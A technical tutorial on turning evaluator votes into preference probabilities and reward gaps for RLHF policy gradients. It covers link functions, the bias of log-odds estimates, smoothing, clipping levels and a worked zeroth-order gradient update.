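# Aggregating Evaluator Votes into Preference Probabilities for Policy Gradient Training

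## Votes, preference models and policy gradients

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a clean backflip by a simulated robot. Usually, an evaluator picks the better of two outputs, and training then makes outputs like the chosen one more common. When the evaluator is another AI model, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

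In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the technique with much of ChatGPT's success. By 2026 it had become one stage in a longer training process, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and mostly handled style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

A single judgement is noisy, so developers often ask several evaluators to compare the same pair of outputs. Aggregation turns their conflicting votes into a number that can be used in training, and mistakes in this step carry over into the trained system.

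### Policies, outputs and the case for comparisons

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions. It assigns a probability to every possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose situation is a prompt and whose action is a response. A robot's policy acts many times in a row, and the full record of situations and actions is called a trajectory. Here, "output" means either a response or a trajectory, since the evaluator judges each as a whole.

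Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward, a number that measures how good an output was. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Their evaluators compared video clips one or two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. To test whether comparisons also help the learning algorithm itself, the team had a program supply the true scores. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons still worked much better, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. The evidence that comparisons are easier for people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help the algorithm. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,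 add that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

A single comparison shows which output won, but not by how much. A panel of evaluators can give some indication of the margin, because a large difference in quality should produce a more lopsided vote than a small one.

### Votes and vote shares

A vote is one evaluator's answer on one pair of outputs. It is 1 if the evaluator prefers the first output and 0 otherwise. The vote share is the fraction of votes for the first output. If 14 of 20 evaluators prefer output A to output B, the vote share is 0.70.

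The vote share estimates the preference probability, which is the chance that an evaluator drawn from the whole population would prefer A. Twenty evaluators might split 14 to 6 whether the true probability is 0.60 or 0.80.

The word "trimming" has two meanings in this literature. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) defines a "trim" operator that raises any vote share below a small constant Δ to Δ and lowers any share above 1 − Δ to 1 − Δ, without discarding any votes. Statisticians more often use "trimming" to mean discarding the most extreme data points before averaging. From here on, "clipping" means moving a share that is outside the allowed range to the nearest edge, and "trimming" means discarding data.

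The two operations do quite different things to the same votes. With Δ = 0.05, clipping turns a unanimous share of 1.00 into 0.95 and leaves 0.70 alone. Trimming the two highest and two lowest votes from the 14–6 split leaves 12 against 4, a share of 0.75. Zhang and Ying clip in order to keep later arithmetic finite. A reader who takes their "trim" for the statistician's version could easily credit the algorithm with a defence against dishonest evaluators that it does not have. (Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, a widely used training algorithm, has a "clipping" step too, but that one limits how far a policy's probabilities move in one update and has nothing to do with votes.)

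### From reward gap to probability and back

The reward gap is $r_A - r_B$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the underlying quality of the two outputs. Nobody observes this gap directly, so measuring it from votes requires an assumption about how it produces votes. That assumption is the link function, an increasing function that turns a reward gap into a preference probability. A gap of zero must give a probability of one half.

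The most common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. It gives each output a positive strength and sets the chance of winning to that output's share of the combined strength. Using $e^{r}$ as the strength keeps it positive whatever the reward:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

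which is the logistic curve. Going backwards is just as short. Call the probability $p$. Then $1-p$ is B's share of the combined strength, the ratio $p/(1-p)$ equals $e^{r_A - r_B}$, and taking logarithms gives

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of $p$. In the running example, the odds are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, and the log-odds are 0.85. If the panel were unanimous, the denominator would be zero and the implied gap would be infinite, which clipping prevents.

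Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the results of these formulas. Votes can therefore determine differences in reward but not its absolute level, as Liu and colleagues stress. Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

The logistic curve can also be derived from a random utility model, which Zhang and Ying trace back to the 1920s. In this model, each evaluator values an output at its shared quality plus a private amount, and picks the output with the larger total. The distribution of the private amounts determines the link function. Amounts that follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, give the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. Normally distributed amounts give the probit model, whose link function is the cumulative normal curve. The linear model uses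 a straight line cut off at 0 and 1 as its link function. The Weibull model, which researchers have used for particular applications, takes its link function from the Weibull distribution.

The table shows how much the choice of link function matters by giving the reward gap that the same share implies under three of them. All three are scaled to have the logistic curve's slope of 1/4 at a gap of zero.

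| Vote share | Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | Probit | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.62 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.71 | 1.96 |

At a vote share of 0.70, the logistic and linear curves give nearly the same gap. At 0.99 the logistic gap is more than twice the linear one, and more votes on the same pair would not settle which is right, because any of the curves can fit a single pair's share. Zhang and Ying (2025) argue in *Sign-SZPO* that a simple, known logistic function does not adequately describe human preferences, which vary over time and across a population. That seems right about people, but in practice it matters mainly for near-unanimous pairs.

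### What a policy gradient is

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers usually written θ. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change those numbers so that expected reward rises. In the form that Lambert gives, simplified here to one output $y$ for one prompt $x$, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

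Here $J$ is the expected reward and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces $y$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes $y$ more likely, and Ψ measures how good $y$ was. The training program samples outputs, multiplies each direction by its Ψ, averages the results and takes a small step. This raises the probability of outputs with positive Ψ and lowers it for those with negative Ψ.

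Subtracting a constant from every reward for a prompt leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so it does not matter that votes cannot determine this constant. Subtracting the average reward also makes gradient estimates less noisy. Errors of scale do change the gradient. If aggregation doubles every reward gap, it doubles the size of the gradient step.

### Three routes from votes to an update

Zhang and Ying's method uses the votes most directly. They make a slightly altered copy of the policy, sample one output from the original and one from the copy, and have a panel vote between them. They clip the copy's vote share and apply the inverse link function to estimate how much better the copy is. They then move the policy's parameters towards or away from the copy's, in proportion to that estimate. This is a zeroth-order method because it estimates the gradient by comparing policies, without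 differentiating a reward.

Its drawback is that every update needs new votes. A thousand updates with ten pairs each and twenty votes per pair would take 200,000 votes. Lambert estimates that a piece of human preference data costs roughly a dollar or more and a piece of AI feedback costs less than a cent, so the votes would cost at least about $200,000 with people and less than $2,000 with AI evaluators.

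The established alternative is to train a reward model, a second neural network that gives any output a score. Training adjusts it so that the winner of each comparison scores higher than the loser, by minimising

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})}}$$

The reward model's training loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the vote the evaluator cast. Once trained, the reward model can supply Ψ for any number of outputs. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. But the policy can drift toward outputs that the reward model scores incorrectly. When the same team collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Developers of language models usually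 penalize the policy for moving too far from a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training.

That penalty makes a third route possible, a preference loss that trains the policy on the votes with no separate reward model. The best-known example is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible policy has a known form: it multiplies the reference policy's probability for each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add to one. Liu and colleagues show how to turn this around and write the reward in terms of the policy. The rescaling constant is the same for both outputs, so it cancels from the reward gap:

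$$r_A - r_B = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]$$

Putting this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss gives an objective that contains only the policy, the reference policy and the votes. Zhang and Ying object that the derivation holds only for single-step problems or for environments where the last action fully determines the next state. It therefore covers text generation, where each new token is added to the text so far, but not a robot moving on uneven ground.

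All three routes use the link function. The direct route applies its inverse to each pair's vote share, so a single extreme share can produce an enormous estimate. Reward models and DPO apply the function itself to predict votes, and they fit many pairs at once.

### Why evaluators disagree

A 14–6 split can come about in at least four ways, and they call for different remedies.

Chance alone can make a panel's vote share differ from the underlying preference probability. If twenty attentive evaluators are drawn from a population in which that probability is exactly 0.70, one panel might split 14–6 and the next 12–8 or 16–4. Collecting more votes reduces this error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias, so extra votes should help more when the evaluators are people than when they are copies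 of one model.

Careless answers bias the vote share, and collecting more votes only makes the biased estimate more precise. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an evaluator answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Under that assumption, the expected vote share is 0.9 times the careful evaluators' preference probability, plus 0.05. A vote share of 0.70 then corresponds to a preference probability of 0.72 among careful evaluators, which raises the log-odds from 0.85 to 0.96. Modeling the error rate can correct this bias, as can estimating each evaluator's reliability and weighting the votes accordingly.

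An evaluator may also vote dishonestly to steer the policy. Suppose four of the twenty are hostile and all vote against A. The sixteen honest evaluators then split 14–2, a share of 0.875 with log-odds of 1.95, and the four hostile votes have removed more than half of the reward gap. Random errors on different pairs partly cancel, but hostile votes may not, because the attacker chooses their direction. Defenses limit how much any small group can move the result, and usually assume a ceiling on the contamination rate, the fraction of corrupted votes or evaluators.

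Finally, the six may have different preferences from the other fourteen. If the fourteen like short answers and the six like thorough ones, every vote is accurate, and 0.70 describes the make-up of the panel. Liu and colleagues argue that the central challenge here is deciding whether to estimate an average, a separate figure for each group, or one for each person. Collecting more data would not settle this, and down-weighting the six as unreliable would suppress a minority's preferences in the training signal.

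You can't tell from a single tally whether the dissenting votes came from carelessness, a different taste or a coordinated attack. Records of who voted for what across many pairs help a good deal, since a careless evaluator's disagreements look random, while people with a shared taste disagree with the majority on the same pairs. But coordinated attackers also disagree with the majority on the same pairs, so from the votes alone they can look exactly like a minority with its own preferences.

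## Estimating a preference probability from a handful of votes

Suppose twenty evaluators vote honestly and independently, each with the same probability $p$ of preferring output A, and split 14–6 by chance alone. A policy update needs a reward gap, and even with this simplest kind of disagreement, a small error in estimating $p$ can become a large error in the gap.

### How far off a vote share can be

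If $k$ of $M$ votes favour A, the vote share is $\hat p = k/M$. Averaged over many possible panels it equals $p$ exactly, so it is an unbiased estimate. Any single panel will miss by some amount, and the standard error gives the typical size of the miss:

$$\text{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

The standard error of the vote share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true preference probability and $n$ is the number of votes. For twenty votes and $p = 0.7$, it is about 0.10. About 95% of panels produce a vote share within two standard errors of $p$, so a 14–6 split is compatible with a preference probability anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 0.9. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many votes.

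The standard error depends on $p$, which nobody knows, and the "two standard errors" rule is unreliable for small panels. Hoeffding's inequality avoids both problems. It limits how far an average of independent votes can stray from its expected value, and it holds for every $p$ and every $M$:

$$P\left(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2M\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting both $\varepsilon$ and the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $M$ gives $\ln 40 / (2 \times 0.05^2)$, so about 740 votes guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs roughly a dollar, which comes to about $740 for one pair of outputs.

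Hoeffding's bound requires that many votes partly because it guarantees the margin even in the worst case. For a margin of plus or minus 0.05, the normal approximation requires 385 votes when $p = 0.5$ and only 139 when $p = 0.9$. With twenty votes, Hoeffding's bound guarantees only plus or minus 0.30, which is too wide to be much use. The slightly looser version that Zhang and Ying use in their proofs would require about 1,200 votes to guarantee plus or minus 0.05. Their simulated panels had 1,000 evaluators, so the vote share was close to the preference probability, but most developers will have far fewer evaluators.

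### What the inverse link does to the error

Under the Bradley-Terry model the estimated reward gap is the log-odds of the vote share. The slope of the log-odds curve is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

and a small error in the share grows by this factor on its way to becoming an error in the gap. The factor is 4 at an even split and rises without limit towards 0 and 1. The vote share itself is more precise near the ends, but not by enough to compensate. Multiplying its standard error by the slope gives an approximate standard error for the log-odds of $1/\sqrt{Mp(1-p)}$. For a panel of twenty:

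| Preference probability | True gap | Slope | SE of vote share | Approximate SE of log-odds | Chance of a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.11 | 0.45 | under 0.001% |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 4.8 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 11.1 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 101 | 0.02 | 2.25 | 82% |

The last column shows the most serious problem. A unanimous vote implies an infinite gap, and at $p = 0.9$ a panel of 20 votes unanimously for A with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12% of the time, even though one evaluator in ten prefers B. With five votes, this happens 59% of the time. Unanimity is rarer in larger panels but always possible, so the raw log-odds has no finite average for any panel size. One unanimous pair in a batch of a thousand makes the batch average infinite.

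An infinite estimate can also go unnoticed. The log-odds of the vote share is the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap, the value that makes the observed votes most probable. Software often finds such estimates by increasing the likelihood step by step until progress slows, so when the estimate is infinite, it stops at some finite value. Kosmidis (2013), in *Bias in parametric estimation*, gives an example in which nine judges rated the bitterness of white wine. A standard statistics package returned 25.1 for one of the temperature effects, with a standard error of 112,073. The maximum likelihood estimate was infinite, and the package returned 25.1 only because its stopping rule ended the search there. A corrected method gave 2.6, with a standard error of 1.5.

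Even when the votes are not unanimous, the estimated log-odds are biased, because the log-odds curve gets steeper towards the ends and errors in the two directions do not cancel. If the true probability is 0.90, a vote share of 0.95 overstates the log-odds by 0.75, while a share of 0.85 understates them by only 0.46.

A Taylor expansion shows how large the effect is. Write $f(p)$ for the log-odds and expand it around the true $p$:

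$$\mathbb{E}[f(\hat p)] \approx f(p) + f'(p)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat p - p] + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(p)\,\mathbb{E}[(\hat p - p)^2]$$

The middle term is zero because the vote share is unbiased. The second derivative is $(2p-1)/[p(1-p)]^2$, and the expected squared error is $p(1-p)/M$. Multiplying these and halving gives

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{2p-1}{2Mp(1-p)}$$

*Inference for binomial probability based on dependent Bernoulli random variables* (Bakbergenuly, Kulinskaya and Morgenthaler, 2016) derives the same expression for medical data and a version for correlated observations, where the bias is larger. The bias is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, which pushes the estimate away from zero. The log-odds of a vote share therefore exaggerates reward gaps on average.

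With twenty votes, the bias is 0.05 at $p = 0.7$, about 6% of the true gap, and 0.22 at $p = 0.9$, about 10%. With five votes, it is 0.19 and 0.89, respectively. The 0.89 should not be taken literally, because the expansion ignores the infinite estimates that unanimous panels produce, and most five-vote panels at $p = 0.9$ are unanimous. In terms of the odds $p/(1-p)$, the bias is half the difference between the odds and their reciprocal, divided by $M$. The odds grow exponentially with the reward gap, so for large gaps the bias does too.

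Logistic regression, which fits log-odds to several variables at once, has the same problem. The simulation study *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* found that logistic regression coefficients are typically too optimistic in small and moderate data sets, mostly because their distribution is skewed.

Averaging over many pairs reduces noise but not bias, so a ten per cent bias can matter in training even though it is small next to a single pair's standard error of 0.75. Bakbergenuly and colleagues make this point about combining many small medical studies, where a confidence interval can narrow around the wrong value. With a thousand pairs, all with $p = 0.9$ and twenty votes each, averaging reduces the standard error from 0.75 to 0.02 and leaves the bias at about 0.22, nine times the remaining standard error. In a mixed batch, biases on pairs that favour A and pairs that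 favour B partly offset each other, though only if the large gaps are evenly balanced between the two sides.

### Three repairs for a 5–0 vote

Five evaluators all prefer A. The raw share is 1.00, and any usable method has to replace it with something smaller.

Clipping at 0.05 gives a gap of 2.94. Adding half a vote to each side turns 5–0 into 5.5–0.5, a share of 0.917 and a gap of 2.40. Adding a whole vote to each side gives $(k+1)/(M+2) = 6/7$, or 0.857, and a gap of 1.79. This last rule gives the posterior mean of $p$ under a uniform prior, which treats all values of $p$ as equally likely before the votes are seen.

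All three methods give finite log-odds for a unanimous vote, but they differ on other tallies. Clipping keeps the log-odds of a 4–1 vote at 1.39, while the half-vote rule lowers them to 1.10 and the uniform prior to 0.92. Clipping also doesn't account for panel size. A 500–0 vote is much better evidence of a large gap than a 5–0 vote, yet clipping at 0.05 gives 2.94 for both. Half-vote smoothing gives 6.91 for the larger panel, because half a vote has little effect among 500.

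The half-vote rule is no arbitrary compromise. *Improved estimation in cumulative link models* (2012) traces it to work by Haldane in 1955 and Anscombe in 1956, who used it to keep log-odds finite and reduce their bias. It works because it adds a second bias that cancels the first. The smoothed share $(k + \tfrac12)/(M+1)$ is on average slightly too close to one half, by $(2p-1)/[2(M+1)]$. Multiplying by the slope $1/[p(1-p)]$ turns this into an understatement of the gap by

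$$\frac{2p-1}{2(M+1)p(1-p)}$$

which is the earlier bias formula with $M+1$ in place of $M$. The two nearly cancel, whatever the value of $p$. *Estimation of heterogeneity variance based on a generalized Q statistic in meta-analysis* calls the result the least biased estimator of log-odds. With twenty votes and a true gap of 2.20, the average half-vote estimate is 2.18.

A more general method gives the same rule. Kosmidis (2021), in *Mean and median bias reduction*, reviews a correction that adds a penalty, the logarithm of the Jeffreys prior, to the log-likelihood. For a single pair of outputs, the penalty is $\tfrac12\log[p(1-p)]$ plus a constant, and maximising the total gives exactly $(k+\tfrac12)/(M+1)$. Kosmidis also covers a weaker penalty that targets the median, so that the estimate is about equally likely to be too high or too low. For one pair, this is equivalent to adding a sixth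 of a vote to each side, so a 5–0 vote implies a gap of 3.43.

Adding half a vote is right only for the logistic link function. The same algebra gives about 0.4 of a vote for the probit model, varying slightly with $p$, and zero for the linear model, whose inverse has no curvature inside its range. *Improved estimation in cumulative link models* warns against adding fixed constants to the counts in more general models, where the bias depends on unknown parameters.

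A less biased estimate can still have a larger error. The table gives exact results for panels of five, calculated from all six possible tallies. "Typical error" is the root mean squared error, which includes both bias and noise.

| Method | Gap for a 5–0 vote | Average estimate, true gap 0.85 | Typical error | Average estimate, true gap 2.20 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip at 0.05 | 2.94 | 1.02 | 1.13 | 2.22 | 0.92 |
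| Half a vote each side | 2.40 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.80 | 0.85 |
| One vote each side | 1.79 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.38 | 0.98 |

At the smaller gap, 0.85, the uniform prior has the largest bias in absolute value but by far the smallest typical error. At the larger gap, 2.20, it has the largest error because it pulls the estimate too far towards zero. Clipping has almost no average bias at 2.20, but only because its overestimates from unanimous panels happen to cancel its underestimates from the others at that gap. Half-vote smoothing is nearly unbiased at 0.85 but clearly too low at 2.20, because the approximate cancellation it relies on fails that far from zero with only five votes.

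Kosmidis's 2013 review recommends checking by simulation whether a reduction in bias is worth the extra variance. Bias matters more when a training program averages over hundreds of pairs, so half-vote smoothing looks like the best default in that case. If each pair's estimate matters by itself and most gaps are modest, the uniform prior is a strong choice. Clipping at 0.05 has the largest error of the three at the modest gap, and its only advantage is simplicity, at least with five votes.

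### The estimator in Vote-based Preference Optimization

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, short for Vote-based Preference Optimization, apply Bayesian smoothing to language-model training. Before seeing any votes, they describe their uncertainty about $p$ by a Beta$(c, c)$ distribution. The Beta family covers probabilities between 0 and 1, and setting its two parameters equal makes the distribution symmetric, so the order in which the outputs appear makes no difference. After $v_1$ votes for the first output and $v_2$ for the second, the updated distribution is Beta$(v_1 + c, v_2 + c)$. They use its mean as the estimate:

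$$\hat p = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

The prior therefore acts like $2c$ imaginary votes, split evenly. A larger $c$ pulls the estimate closer to one half. Cho and colleagues considered drawing a random value from the updated distribution at every training step, but used its mean instead to keep training stable.

The main experiments use $c = 1$. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, so VPO's estimator is the $(k+1)/(M+2)$ rule from the 5–0 example. Setting $c = \tfrac12$ would give half-vote smoothing. Cho and colleagues tried five values of $c$ between 0.3 and 100 on one model, not including one half, and got the best results with 1.

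They illustrate the method with three tallies. A 101–9 vote gives 0.91, a 15–14 vote gives 0.52, and a 14–9 vote gives 0.60. They call the last figure moderate because 23 votes are too few to support a strong preference. That explanation overstates the prior's effect, since the raw vote share is already 0.61. For all three tallies, the smoothed estimate is within 0.01 of the raw share, so almost all of the improvement over a winner-takes-all label comes from using the vote share. Smoothing matters when votes are scarce. A single vote gives 0.67, while the raw share is 1.00.

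The formula also assumes that each vote is an independent comparison of the two outputs, and neither of the paper's data sets meets this assumption. One consists of Reddit comments, and a comment's "votes" are its upvotes minus its downvotes plus one. Readers vote on each comment separately and can upvote both, so 101–9 does not mean that 110 people compared the two. The other has scores from 1 to 10 assigned by GPT-4, which Cho and colleagues convert to votes by raising 2 to the power of the score. A 10 against an 8 becomes 1,024 votes to 256. Except at the lowest scores, each extra point doubles the odds, and the total number of votes does not reflect the amount of evidence. The estimator may still produce useful training targets for these data sets, but it accounts for the amount of evidence only when votes are independent comparisons.

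There is a further catch for anyone who wants a reward gap. The mean of the updated distribution minimises the expected squared error of the probability, and VPO uses a probability as its training target, so the choice suits its purpose. It does not minimise the error of the log-odds. After a 5–0 vote with a uniform prior, the log-odds of the average probability is 1.79, but the average of the log-odds is

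$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15 = 2.28$$

For a general tally, the average log-odds is this kind of sum up to $v_1$ minus the same sum up to $v_2$. So the same prior and votes give two estimates of the gap that differ by more than a quarter. A program that feeds log-odds into a policy gradient should use the larger estimate, if it uses a uniform prior at all.

### Choosing the clip level

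Clipping has one strong argument in its favour. Suppose that the reward gap is never larger than some known bound $H$. Then the preference probability cannot be above $\sigma(H)$ or below $\sigma(-H)$, where $\sigma$ is the link function, and a vote share outside that range must be wrong. This gives Zhang and Ying's rule for the clip level:

$$\Delta = \min\{\sigma(-H),\ 1-\sigma(H)\}$$

For the Bradley-Terry model, the two terms are equal and $\Delta = \sigma(-H) = 1/(1+e^{H})$. A bound of $H = 2$ gives a clip level of $\Delta = 0.12$, a bound of 3 gives 0.047, and a bound of 5 gives 0.007. A clip level of 0.05 corresponds to a maximum gap of $H = 2.94$.

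With $\Delta$ set this way, clipping can never make the estimated probability worse. A share inside the range does not change. A share above $1 - \Delta$ is also above the true probability, so lowering it to $1 - \Delta$ moves it towards the truth without passing it, and the same holds at the lower end. Hoeffding's bound therefore applies to the clipped share just as it does to the raw one. (Hostile votes are a separate matter, since they can shift a share a long way without taking it outside the range.)

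Zhang and Ying then bound the error in the reward gap. Let $L$ be the steepest slope of the inverse link function between $\Delta$ and $1 - \Delta$. The expected error is at most

$$L\sqrt{\frac{2\log M}{M}} + \frac{2H}{M^2}$$

which shrinks as the panel grows. But $L$ deserves a closer look than it usually gets. For the Bradley-Terry model it equals $e^{H} + 2 + e^{-H}$, so it grows exponentially with the largest gap. With $H = 3$ and 1,000 votes the bound is 2.6, almost as large as the biggest gap allowed. The actual standard error at that gap is about 0.15. The theorem is correct, but it is no guide to how many votes a real project needs. This sensitivity is not special to clipping. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025), which studies a different algorithm, also uses the slope of the link function between $-H$ and $H$ to measure how hard it is to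 recover rewards from preferences.

The rule is also hard to follow in practice. In Zhang and Ying's theory, $H$ is the number of steps in a trajectory, and the average reward per step is scaled to between 0 and 1. Their experiment has 20 steps, so the rule would give a clip level of about two billionths, and a unanimous vote would imply a gap of 20. They used 0.001 instead, which caps the gap at 6.91 under the Bradley-Terry model. With 1,000 evaluators, the closest split to unanimity is 999–1, a share of exactly 0.999, so clipping changes only unanimous votes and treats them as 999–1.

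The same setting would be a poor choice for a small panel. With twenty votes, a 19–1 split implies a gap of 2.94 and a 20–0 split clipped at 0.001 implies 6.91, so one changed vote more than doubles the estimate. The table, again calculated exactly, shows how different clip levels affect the estimates from a twenty-vote panel.

| Clip level Δ | Largest possible estimate | Average estimate, true gap 2.20 | Standard deviation | Average estimate, true gap 4.60 |
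|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 1.99 | 0.34 | 2.20 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 2.28 | 0.61 | 2.93 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 2.48 | 0.96 | 4.28 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 2.76 | 1.64 | 6.17 |

Tightening the clip from 0.001 to 0.05 cuts the standard deviation at a gap of 2.20 by almost two thirds and removes most of the exaggeration. But a gap of 4.60 comes out as 2.93 (last column), and more votes won't fix that, because the clip caps estimates at 2.94. A policy update therefore gives an enormous improvement the same credit as a large one. That seems acceptable when votes are few and most pairs are close, but not when the panel is large enough to measure big gaps properly.

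Careless evaluators are another reason to consider clipping at 0.05. If evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the preference probability for the whole population lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so a share of 0.98 must be partly due to chance. Correcting for random answers changes the gap much more near the ends of this range than at 0.70, where it adds only 0.11. A share of 0.90 corresponds to 0.944 among careful evaluators and a gap of 2.83, compared with plain log-odds of 2.20. A share of 0.95 corresponds to certainty and an infinite gap. Anyone who corrects for random answers therefore needs to clip the raw share to a narrower range than 0.05 to 0.95, or clip again after the correction.

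If developers don't know a bound on the reward gap, they could measure one by having a large panel judge a few pairs with an obviously better output, such as a correct answer against gibberish. If the better outputs get only 97% of the votes even in those pairs, a clip level of 0.03 loses very little information, and a smaller one mostly adds noise.

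## Computing a policy gradient from clipped vote shares

A clipped vote share gives a finite reward gap for one pair of outputs, but updating the policy requires a direction and a distance to move all its parameters. Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient (ZPG), the algorithm for which Zhang and Ying devised their clipping rule, computes both from votes without a reward model.

### One update, line by line

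Before training, the developer chooses starting parameters θ, a learning rate α, a clip level Δ and a perturbation distance μ. If the policy has $d$ parameters, each update consists of seven steps:

1. Draw a random direction $v$, a list of $d$ numbers whose squares add up to 1. All directions are equally likely.
2. Build a perturbed policy with parameters $\theta + \mu v$.
3. Sample $N$ pairs of trajectories, each with one trajectory from the perturbed policy and one from the current policy.
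4. Collect $M$ votes on each pair. A vote counts as 1 if it favours the perturbed policy's trajectory.
5. Clip each vote share to the range from Δ to 1 − Δ, and call the result $p_n$.
6. Apply the inverse link function to every $p_n$, average the resulting reward gaps, and multiply by $d/\mu$ and by $v$:

$$\hat g = \frac{d}{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sigma^{-1}(p_n)\right)v$$

7. Replace θ with $\theta + \alpha \hat g$.

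The votes affect the update only through the average in brackets, so a million votes, a thousand on each of a thousand pairs, produce a single number. If that number is positive, the parameters move towards the perturbed policy, and if it is negative, they move away.

Here is one update for a policy with two parameters, currently (1.00, −0.50). With μ = 0.5 and a random direction of (0.6, 0.8), the perturbed policy has parameters (1.30, −0.10). Twenty evaluators vote on each of four pairs, the clip level is 0.05, and the link function is logistic.

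| Votes for the perturbed policy | Vote share | After clipping | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 9 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 7 of 20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.62 |

The average gap is 0.74. Multiplying by $d/\mu = 2/0.5 = 4$ gives 2.97, and multiplying that by the direction gives $\hat g = (1.78, 2.38)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new parameters are (1.18, −0.26).

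Almost all of this movement comes from the third pair, the unanimous one, because the other three gaps nearly cancel. With a clip level of 0.001, the unanimous vote would count as 6.91 and the step would be 2.3 times as long. So in small batches the clip level partly acts as a second learning rate, and a developer who changes one may have to retune the other.

ZPG inverts the link function before it averages, and this order affects the result. Pooling all 80 votes first gives a 50 to 30 split, which has log-odds of 0.51 rather than 0.74. Pooling would make infinite estimates much rarer, but it would estimate the wrong quantity. The difference in expected reward between two policies is the average of the reward gaps, which generally differs from the log-odds of the average probability.

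### Where the factor d/μ comes from

Let $J(\theta)$ be the policy's expected reward. For a small perturbation, $J$ changes almost in a straight line:

$$J(\theta + \mu v) - J(\theta) \approx \mu\, \nabla J(\theta)\cdot v$$

Dividing by μ gives the slope of $J$ in the direction $v$. Multiplying this slope by $v$ gives a vector that is, on average, $1/d$ of the gradient, because the squares of the $d$ entries of $v$ add up to 1 and so each averages $1/d$. The factor $d$ corrects for this.

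A single update can still point in a poor direction. Suppose the true gradient is (2, −1). In the direction (0.6, 0.8) the slope is 0.4, and a perfect estimate of it gives $\hat g = (0.48, 0.64)$, which moves the second parameter the wrong way. In the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) the slope is 2.2 and $\hat g = (3.52, -2.64)$. The two estimates average to (2, −1). With 100 parameters, a random direction typically makes an angle of about 84 degrees with the gradient, so most of each step is perpendicular to the gradient and later steps have to cancel it.

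This method is closely related to the policy gradient formula that multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ by a reward, though it looks different. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that a zeroth-order method with normally distributed perturbations is equivalent to REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, on a one-step problem with a baseline subtracted from the reward. On four test functions, the two methods' progress curves were almost identical. Zhang and Ying instead draw their directions from a sphere for numerical stability, and note that normally distributed directions would also work.

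### Perturbing a few parameters at a time

Perturbing every parameter of a large network takes a lot of memory. Zhang and Ying therefore give a second version, Zeroth-Order Block-Coordinate Policy Gradient (ZBCPG), which picks $K$ of the $d$ parameters at random and changes each by $+\mu/\sqrt{K}$ or $-\mu/\sqrt{K}$ with equal probability. The rest of the update and the convergence rate are the same. A developer could perturb one layer at a time, or test several blocks in parallel.

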